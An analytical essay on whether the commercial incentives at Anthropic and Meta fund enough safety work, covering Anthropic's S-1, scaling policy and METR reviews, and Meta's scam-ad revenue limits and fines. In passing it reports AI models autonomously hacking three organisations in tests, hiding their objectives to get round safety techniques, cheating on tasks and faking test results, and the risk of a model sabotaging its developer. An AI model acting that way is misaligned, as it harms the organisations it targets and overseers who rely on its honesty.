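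Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure for a year earlier. Whatever Anthropic spends on safety, it hasn't kept customers away. Growth slowed that quarter, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked to a period when Claude compared badly with rival models in practical use. If he is right, buyers reacted quickly to a change in quality. They might not react to a cut in the alignment team, because they probably wouldn't know about it.

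How much a customer can notice depends on the kind of safety work:

| Safety work | Who is hurt if it fails | What a paying customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an AI agent from deleting the wrong files | The customer | The failure, often the same day |
| Making an agent ignore hostile instructions hidden in a web page | The customer, and people whose data it holds | Some failures, through its own tests or after an attack |
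| Banning fraudsters who use the model | The people they defraud | Almost nothing |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Potentially anyone | Mostly the harmless questions that the model refuses |
| Research on controlling future systems | Potentially anyone | Nothing for years |

If a model's safeguards against biological weapons block a biology student's innocent question, the student may complain or switch to another model. Customers don't notice when the same safeguards prevent an attack, so a company can lose business by doing this kind of safety work even when the work is worth doing.

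Defenders of the business case can reply that buyers use the practices they can see to judge the ones they can't. A company that is careful with its customers' files is probably careful about other things, especially if the same engineers handle both. But a company short of chips could protect the work its customers notice and cut the rest, and outsiders might not find out for years.

The business case for safety is weakest when it comes to preventing very large disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* puts Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion. Suppose there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that did $10 trillion of harm. Removing that risk would be worth $10 billion a year to society but at most about $1 billion a year to the shareholders. A safety programme that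 removed it for $3 billion a year would be well worth the money to society, but it would cost the shareholders more than it saved them.

Stricter liability would give Anthropic more reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but only up to the amount it could pay. Insurance might not cover the rest. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

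### Better products and regulators' trust

Safety research has improved products before. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published a method for training AI systems on human preferences. People compare two outputs, and the developer trains the system towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. It reported in a 2022 paper that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger.

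This success also limits the argument, because a product team has every reason to pay for a method that makes its product that much better. The safety budget matters for research that doesn't improve a product, or doesn't yet.

Anthropic has another selfish reason to fund alignment research, because it relies heavily on its own models and could itself be harmed if they were misaligned. In the passages that Nolan quotes from the filing, the company tells investors that Claude writes "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly does its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore sabotage Anthropic's own systems or the training of its successors.

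The same automation also gives Anthropic a reason to resist its safety staff. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A safety team that wanted to slow the automated research would be asking the company to delay its main plan for making money.

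Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows that a company can lose official trust over limits it sets for ethical reasons. According to Nolan, Anthropic refused to permit every lawful government use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

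Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases. Other regulators may still think better of the company because of it. A safety record can't win the trust of both an official who worries about biological weapons and a general who wants fewer restrictions, because they want different things.

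The dispute with the Pentagon is also good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for a principle, but it is weaker evidence about the safety team's budget. Refusing a customer takes no researchers or chips, so a company could hold firm against the Pentagon and still refuse its alignment team's requests for compute.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A safety mission may help Anthropic hire people who would turn down an ordinary AI company. But some of them will leave if they stop believing in it, and they may say so in public.

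Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he posted on X, accusing both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's when he left OpenAI.

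Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic called the posts "broadly accurate". The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

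Coxon wasn't on a safety team, and he complained about the race between the companies, not about budgets, so his resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic gives its safety staff too few resources. It does count against the claim that the mission keeps people at the company, although one departure can't show how many others stay because of the mission. Those who stayed may also have done so partly for money, since the company was weeks away from filing to sell shares.

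The replies are more informative than the resignation because they show that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic could say publicly that the company had no plan. Some former OpenAI staff, by contrast, had feared losing their equity if they criticised OpenAI. Such openness helps outsiders learn about problems. But Hubinger's reply leaves open whether the plan is missing because his team lacks people and chips or because nobody yet knows how to control such a system. A bigger budget would help much more if the team already had promising ideas it couldn't afford to test.

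### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so companies tend to write it cautiously and list every risk their lawyers can identify.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as an asset mainly in its account of who controls the company. The company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board. On most other matters, the founders' special share will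 carry 50.1% of the votes.

This structure should protect directors who want to spend money on safety from shareholders who would prefer a dividend, but it doesn't oblige the directors to spend any particular amount. It also leaves the founders a lot of power. According to Mowshowitz, they can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. If the founders decided that a safety team was a luxury, outside shareholders could not force them to keep it.

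The filing gives far more space to safety as a risk. Nolan counts about 94 pages of threats to the business out of roughly 300. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got round them. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models hacked three organisations on their own during tests, an accident similar to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

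Among these risks, Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. A safety team would then need more people and compute to be as confident about the next model as it was about the last one, and a flat budget would leave it less confident.

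In the Fortune opinion article *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair description, but the form exists to protect investors. Harm to an outsider belongs in it if the harm could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost sale for the company. The form therefore leaves out harm to outsiders that would not cost the company money, and a safety team's budget has the same gap.

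The cost of safety is harder to find in a company's accounts. American accounting rules don't require a separate line for it, and the salaries and chips can be counted under larger categories such as research. Anthropic's third-quarter results do show how much compute can strain a budget. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. In the amended filing of 2 November, which Rijo describes, it blamed mainly $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. It said the short-term compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

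When a company is renting extra chips at a premium, cutting safety work lets it rent fewer of them and save money at the higher price. Suppose that safety monitoring and testing used as much compute as a tenth of what Anthropic rented on short-term contracts, a share invented for illustration. Stopping that work would have saved about $500 million in the quarter and removed most of the operating loss. Any finance department could do this calculation, but nobody has reported that Anthropic considered making the cut.

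Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's "willingness to pay real costs for safety". If so, that is an awkward choice for a company that believes safety is good for business, because one would expect it to boast about the spending. But this is one close reader's interpretation, and cautious lawyers could make the filing read this way even if the company spent generously on safety.

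### The change to the scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. The first version, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

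The reasoning was that no single company can provide every safeguard. According to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic said that future protections might be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. This makes sense, because if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, one of them will still build the dangerous model a little later, and the careful company will have fewer customers and less influence. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the S-1. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will slow development only if the others do too.

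However, any company in the race could give this reason, including the least careful one. The promise to pause was also valuable because it would have applied when pausing was expensive. And the reasoning is hard to reconcile with the business case. If safeguards paid for themselves through loyal customers and better products, Anthropic wouldn't need its rivals to adopt them as well. The safeguards that require collective action presumably cost more than they bring in.

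The policy has dropped the old promise and relies more on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and allows for outside review. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence came from a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions.

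Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months, which led it to revise its assessment of the danger from known chemical and biological weapons. A larger team might have found the gap sooner, though well-staffed teams miss things too. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting a failure that outsiders would probably never have found.

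In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that if a model crosses a company's risk threshold in a way that looks harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model that stays below the threshold. He objects that a commitment means little unless the company keeps it when it seems unnecessary.

Anthropic faces extra safety requirements if it reaches a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 2 November it told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

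### What METR saw and what the public could read

METR gained unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

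METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

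Readers can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

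This is a reasonable safety argument. If AI progress is already dangerously fast, publishing methods for speeding it up would be reckless. But a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets a few weeks before selling shares would delete many of the same paragraphs, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see what was left out.

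Terms for external reviewers have improved. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had access to far more material and had the right to disclose any redactions by Anthropic and to say whether the findings depended on what was removed.

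METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

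METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. This matters because a company that sets its own threshold, measures its own progress and writes its own public summary can choose the interpretation that suits it each time without saying anything false.

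When AI progress speeds up, a safety team's testing also takes up more of the time between advances. If testing a new model properly takes six weeks, it fills less than a quarter of that time when a given jump in capability takes 26 weeks, but almost half when the same jump takes 13. AI can speed up testing as well, and Anthropic already uses Claude for safety research, but the team then relies on the kind of system it is supposed to be testing.

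METR was studying the speed of progress, so its findings don't show how much Anthropic spends on safety. But it looked at headcount and compute, two of the things an outsider would need to work that out. An evaluator with the same access could ask what share of the staff and compute went to safety, and whether that share was rising. Unlike research methods, a single percentage would help rivals little, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions would hardly apply to it.

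### Comparing Anthropic with its rivals

A fair comparison with Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI would need each company's safety headcount and the share of compute its safety staff use. The companies would also have to count in the same way, since one might include engineers who build abuse filters while another counts only alignment researchers. The promise of compute to Superalignment showed that a percentage is ambiguous unless the company defines the total.

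Companies' willingness to let evaluators in is easier to compare. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the danger of misaligned AI agents inside the companies. xAI did not take part. Participation is useful evidence that a company accepts some scrutiny, but it doesn't show how large the company's safety team is.

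The behaviour of finished models is easier still to measure. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker showing that some AI models cheat on tasks far more often than others. Differences in safety budgets might contribute to this, but the models' age, size or training might matter more, and nobody can tell these causes apart without budget figures.

A low cheating rate may reflect ordinary product work rather than the efforts of a safety team, because customers notice cheating. A programmer who finds that an agent has faked a test result will be annoyed, and a product manager will want it fixed. A low rate also wouldn't show whether the company had enough people studying biological weapons or the control of future systems.

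Even a complete set of budgets would not show what safety spending achieves, since a company might spend heavily because its models behave badly. A better test would be for one company to train two versions of the same model, give its safety team more compute for one of them, and have Gray Swan or METR test both without knowing which was which.

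## Meta's scam-advertising team and its revenue limit

AI companies have not published how they decide what a safety team may cost them. Leaked documents show how Meta decided this for one team, the staff who vetted suspicious advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. In the first half of 2025, the team was not supposed to cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, while Meta was earning billions of dollars from ads it considered likely scams. Meta had also compared that income with the fines it expected to pay, which were much smaller.

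Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on the documents in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured them for the work and has the stories on its website. The documents came from Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety departments and covered about four years. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said they gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach". Readers can't judge how selective that view is, because they have only the passages Reuters chose to quote or describe.

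### The revenue guardrail

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue that year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta later found that the true figure was lower, because many of the ads were legitimate, but he wouldn't give the new number. Meta also estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a celebrity or a well-known brand.

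The 0.15% limit comes from a document dated February 2025. Meta took in $90 billion in the first half of that year, so the limit for that period was about $135 million. The manager in charge urged caution, writing, "We have specific revenue guardrails", meaning ceilings on how much revenue a safety team's actions may cost the company. The manager noted that this ceiling had to cover revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams.

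Like an ordinary cost centre, this team had a limit on its own spending, but it also had a limit on how much it could reduce other people's sales. Hiring more investigators would not have raised that second limit. The $135 million limit is just under 4% of the $3.5 billion. If a quarter of the blocked revenue had come from honest advertisers, the team could have blocked only about $101 million of revenue from scam ads, or 2.9%.

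Those percentages are correct only if Meta loses the full price of every ad it blocks. It may lose less, because it sells advertising space by auction and the next-highest bidder can take the slot. If other advertisers replaced half of the lost revenue, the team could have blocked $270 million of ads, almost 8% of the $3.5 billion, before reaching the limit. Reuters doesn't report whether Meta counted the full price of blocked ads or only the revenue that other advertisers didn't replace.

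Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some other leaked figures support him. In 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that together had been bringing in $67 million a month. Two months of that income is $134 million, nearly the whole allowance, so Meta was either willing to exceed 0.15% or didn't count removals like these.

But even a soft limit can affect what staff dare to propose. In May 2025 employees found that 800 accounts run through Chinese advertising agencies had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking ads in a month. One asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible. A colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement staff instead proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, and wanted to check first that the people responsible for advertising growth didn't object. Stone said that these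 numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

There is good reason to have some limit, because automated systems make mistakes, and a florist whose ads disappear the week before Valentine's Day could lose a large part of the year's profit. But under a limit on total lost revenue, a dollar from a scammer counts the same as a dollar from the florist. Meta could have protected honest advertisers by limiting only the revenue lost through mistaken blocks, which it could estimate by checking a sample, and let the team remove as many scams as it could find.

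### Weighing fines against revenue

According to one document, Meta regarded fines over scam ads as certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion. The riskier scam ads brought in $7 billion a year, so $1 billion was about 52 days of that revenue. If Meta kept 40 cents of each dollar as profit, it would earn back $1 billion in about 130 days.

Another document, from November 2024, similarly said that revenue from these ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". It also said Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily agree to vet advertisers more carefully. Stone denied that this was company policy.

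Economists who study law would have predicted the comparison. A company that cares only about money keeps spending on precautions until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments. Let *x* be its spending on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of harm given that spending, and *L* what the company must pay if the harm happens. The company chooses *x* to minimise *x + p(x)L*. The best choice for society minimises *x + p(x)H*, where *H* is the total harm. When *L* is smaller than *H*, the company spends too little on precautions, like the company in the hypothetical example that cut its $10 million safety team.

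The economist Steven Shavell analysed one cause of this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, like Anthropic in the example of the $10 trillion accident, has too little reason to take care and less reason to buy insurance.

Meta could easily pay $1 billion, or several times that, so it isn't judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. It expects to pay little because the penalties are small, uncertain or slow to arrive. This affects its precautions in much the same way as being unable to pay would. But raising the fine could make a rich firm more careful, whereas it does nothing to one that already can't pay.

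A fine's estimated cost to a company today is the amount of the fine times the chance of having to pay it, discounted for the delay. The fines, chances and delays below are made up, except for the $1 billion, and the discount rate is 10% a year.

| Fine | Chance of paying | Delay | Expected cost today | Equivalent in revenue from the riskier scam ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | None | $1 billion | 52 days |
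| $1 billion | 50% | None | $500 million | 26 days |
| $1 billion | 50% | 5 years | $310 million | 16 days |
| $10 billion | 50% | 5 years | $3.1 billion | 162 days |
| $10 billion | 100% | None | $10 billion | 521 days |

Delay also helps the company because the ads keep earning money while the case goes on. At $7 billion a year, they would earn $35 billion in five years, and a $1 billion fine at the end would be less than 3% of that.

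A fine can make up for a low chance of punishment if it is large enough. If courts punish one offence in four, and each does $100 million of harm, the fine has to be $400 million for the offender to expect to pay $100 million per offence. The harm from scam ads is the victims' losses, which are probably bigger than Meta's revenue from the ads, because a scammer who pays $1 for advertising presumably expects to take more than $1 from the people who see it. A fine equal to all of that revenue would therefore probably cover only part of the harm.

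The most important question for the team's budget is how much removing one more scam ad lowers the expected fine. If Meta expected to pay $1 billion whether it removed 4% of the scam ads or 40%, the extra work would save it no money.

### Taiwan's fine for each ad

Taiwan designed its penalty differently. In 2023 it passed a law requiring platforms to verify the identity of people who advertise financial products. When officials weren't satisfied with Meta's response, they extended the demand to all advertisers and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. Meta's staff worked out that the fines could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

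Before the rule, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its policies against false advertising or banned products. Fines of $180,000 each for 1,900 illegal ads would have cost Meta the same amount. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations, so the threat of fines influenced Meta more than the fines themselves.

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much bigger falls over the past year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it counted narrower categories. It had also introduced its own ad-scanning software and a website where citizens could report ads.

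When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often to people in other countries, which moved some of the harm there and recovered much of the revenue. Staff warned of this and concluded that Meta would be relocating scams more than fighting them unless it enforced verification globally.

Verifying every advertiser worldwide would have cost Meta about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue ($7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue). Staff thought they could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. Meta chose a "reactive only" approach and accepted universal verification only where the law required it. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

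Meta had also estimated that it might owe as much as $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' losses to scams. That was more than nine times the fines it expected, so a duty to compensate victims would have given it a much stronger reason to enlarge its anti-scam budget.

### Other limits on enforcement

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. That threshold would be right if banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one, because at 95% certainty an advertiser is 19 times as likely to be fraudulent as honest. If the system accurately rated 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be frauds, about 90 of them would be cheating people, and Meta would ban none of the 100. A company that loses money when it bans an honest customer, but doesn't pay for the victims' losses, has a reason to prefer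 a high threshold.

Meta gave big advertisers even more leeway. According to the documents, it would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

Meta charged higher ad prices to suspected scammers who fell below the threshold. Suppose an honest shop bids $10 for a slot and a suspected scammer has to beat that bid by 30%, which means bidding at least $13. A scammer who bids $12 loses, while one who bids $15 wins but pays Meta $13 instead of a little over $10. These "penalty bids" reduce the number of scam ads while raising Meta's income from each one that remains.

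Stone said the policy aimed to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. If so, Meta gave up some money to reduce fraud, and critics are unfair to describe the policy purely as a way to profit from scammers. However, the scammers best able to afford the higher price are probably those who take the most from each victim, and the extra money goes to Meta rather than to the victims.

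In October 2024 executives showed chief executive Mark Zuckerberg a plan for what they called a moderate approach, in which Meta would concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would act soon. After the meeting, executives set a target of cutting the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and to 5.8% in 2027. It would be hard to cut the share by 2.8 percentage points in a year while losing only 0.15% of revenue, unless honest advertisers took over most of the space. The guardrail may therefore have covered only part of the company's work on scams.

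Meta feared that Japan would introduce a law on advertiser verification. Its staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people used to look for fraud in the Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. They repeated those searches and deleted the scams that came up, until they went four days without finding any. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan didn't introduce the law, and Meta used the tactic in other countries.

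Stone replied that the deleted ads disappeared from the platforms as well as from the library. That protected some people, but once staff clean up the searches that regulators run, those searches are no longer a fair sample of what users see. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Meta also cut the staff and computing power available for this work. In 2022 it told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these could upset public figures and advertisers. By early 2023 it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, even though work that protects paying customers is the kind of safety work most likely to survive on commercial grounds. It was also putting so much computing power into virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff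 to limit their use of it and just "keep the lights on". OpenAI's Superalignment team similarly lost out in a competition for chips.

Safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Meta aimed to cut that share to no more than 75%, which would mean acting on about 25,000 valid reports a week instead of 4,000. Stone said that Meta had substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads in recent years, but Reuters gives no headcount.

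### The anti-scam team for China

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies use them to advertise to people abroad. These companies spent $18.4 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned things. Meta created a team to reduce these ads, and in the second half of 2024 their share fell to 9%.

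Late that year, the team was asked to pause its work because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document. Meta then disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese advertising agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By the middle of 2025, banned ads were back up to about 16% of revenue from China.

Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered it to disband but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including China. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, reported that Stone also said the company's teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams. However, in February 2025 managers dropped the aim of making Chinese ads as clean as those from the rest of the world and settled for keeping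 China's share of the global harm steady. Stone said this was part of focusing on the most serious harms worldwide.

A drop from 19% to 9% and a rebound after the team closed looks like strong evidence that the team worked. Several other things could explain part of it:

- **New agencies.** When Meta lifted the freeze, newly approved agencies brought in ads worth $240 million a year, half of which broke the rules. That is only about 0.7% of Meta's revenue from China, so unless these agencies grew very quickly, they explain little of the seven-point rise. Stone said Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024.
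- **Less honest advertising.** The share of banned ads can rise without any extra fraud if honest companies spend less. The retailers Shein and Temu, which were not the source of the problem, together spent about $17 million a day in mid-2024, or $6.2 billion a year. Even if both had stopped advertising completely, the share would have risen from 9% to less than 14%.
- **More fraud everywhere.** Stone said that scams were "spiking across the internet", partly because of organised crime. But he also said that users' reports of scam ads on Meta had fallen by well over half in 15 months. If that is a good measure, the trend on Meta's own platforms was going the other way.
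- **Scammers adapting.** The crackdown lasted only about half a year. Fraudulent advertisers might have found ways round the team's methods by mid-2025 even if Meta had kept it.

The last of these is the hardest to rule out. Because Meta changed several policies at about the same time, the figures also don't show how much of the effect came from the team's work and how much from the rules it was enforcing. Meta could have tested this by keeping the team's methods in place for a random half of its Chinese agencies and comparing the two halves. Still, the team and its tools probably caused most of the original fall, and closing the team probably caused much of the rebound.

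If nobody had replaced the lost ads, the team's success would have cost Meta ten percentage points of its China revenue, or about $1.8 billion a year. That is almost seven times the loss the 0.15% guardrail would have allowed over a full year. Safety teams often struggle because they can't measure the harm they prevent. This one had a good measurement within six months, and Meta still closed the team. Better measurement may not protect a safety team if it also makes the lost revenue easier to see.

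Rob Leathern, who ran Facebook's business integrity operations before leaving the company, told Lazarus that Meta could reduce the rate of banned ads by measuring how many each agency brought in and dropping the worst agencies. He also argued that scams threaten Meta's business, because people who stop trusting ads respond less to all of them. That would give Meta a commercial reason to rebuild the team, though the harm to its business would build slowly.

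### Regulators, courts and Meta in 2026

Meta has since moved towards the policy it had resisted. In March, Meta (2026) said verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Meta's earlier analysis in Taiwan suggests this will reduce the problem but not solve it, since verified advertisers there still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. The announcement came four months after the first Reuters story, but competition may have mattered as well as fear of regulation, because Google had already verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

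Meta also said that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Without knowing how many it missed, nobody can tell whether the team had enough resources. EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown* describes a small outside test in which European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspect ads to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the companies took down 27%. The groups chose ads that had already got through the filters, so the result doesn't contradict Meta's 92%.

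Meta faced verdicts and a settlement over child safety in 2026, but it has had more success in American courts against lawsuits over scam ads. In June a federal judge threw out a case about fraudsters' property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Another judge dismissed two proposed class actions over ads for share-price scams that had cost investors nearly $30 million. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that the judge relied on a recent ruling that federal securities law bars such state-law claims.

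Meta also relies on Section 230, an American law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what other people post. In August it used this defence against a suit over fake investment ads that showed real financial advisers' faces (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America, which is fighting Meta in a separate case, argues that the law doesn't give Meta such sweeping immunity (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Each dismissal makes Meta less likely to have to pay, which weakens the financial case for a bigger anti-scam team.

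Governments may be harder for Meta to defeat. In May, Santa Clara County in California sued the company, seeking penalties, repayment of victims' losses and a court order to change its practices. Meta replied that the suit relied on a Reuters report that "distorts our motives", and promised to fight it (Wagner, 2026, *Santa Clara County is suing Meta over allegations it profited from scam*). The county also accuses Meta of limiting its anti-scam work to protect revenue (Quartz, 2026), so the guardrail that saved Meta money in 2025 could expose it to penalties and repayments.

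In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over the ads. The state attorney general's office claims in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta helped to create scam ads and aim them at the people most likely to respond. This claim might get round Section 230, because it accuses Meta of its own conduct as well as of publishing other people's ads. The courts haven't yet decided either government's case.

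Meta faces its biggest potential fine in Europe, where the European Commission announced on 3 December a preliminary finding that the company had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, by failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists possible remedies, including advertiser verification and "adequate training and resources" for the people who review ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

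The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be over $12 billion, or about 20 months of revenue from the riskier scam ads. Actual fines have been well below the 6% ceiling. PPC Land (2026) cites penalties of €120 million for X and €200 million for the retailer Temu. Meta is much bigger and might get a bigger fine, but one the size of Temu's would equal less than two weeks of revenue from those ads.

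## Meta's child-safety researchers and the company's lawyers

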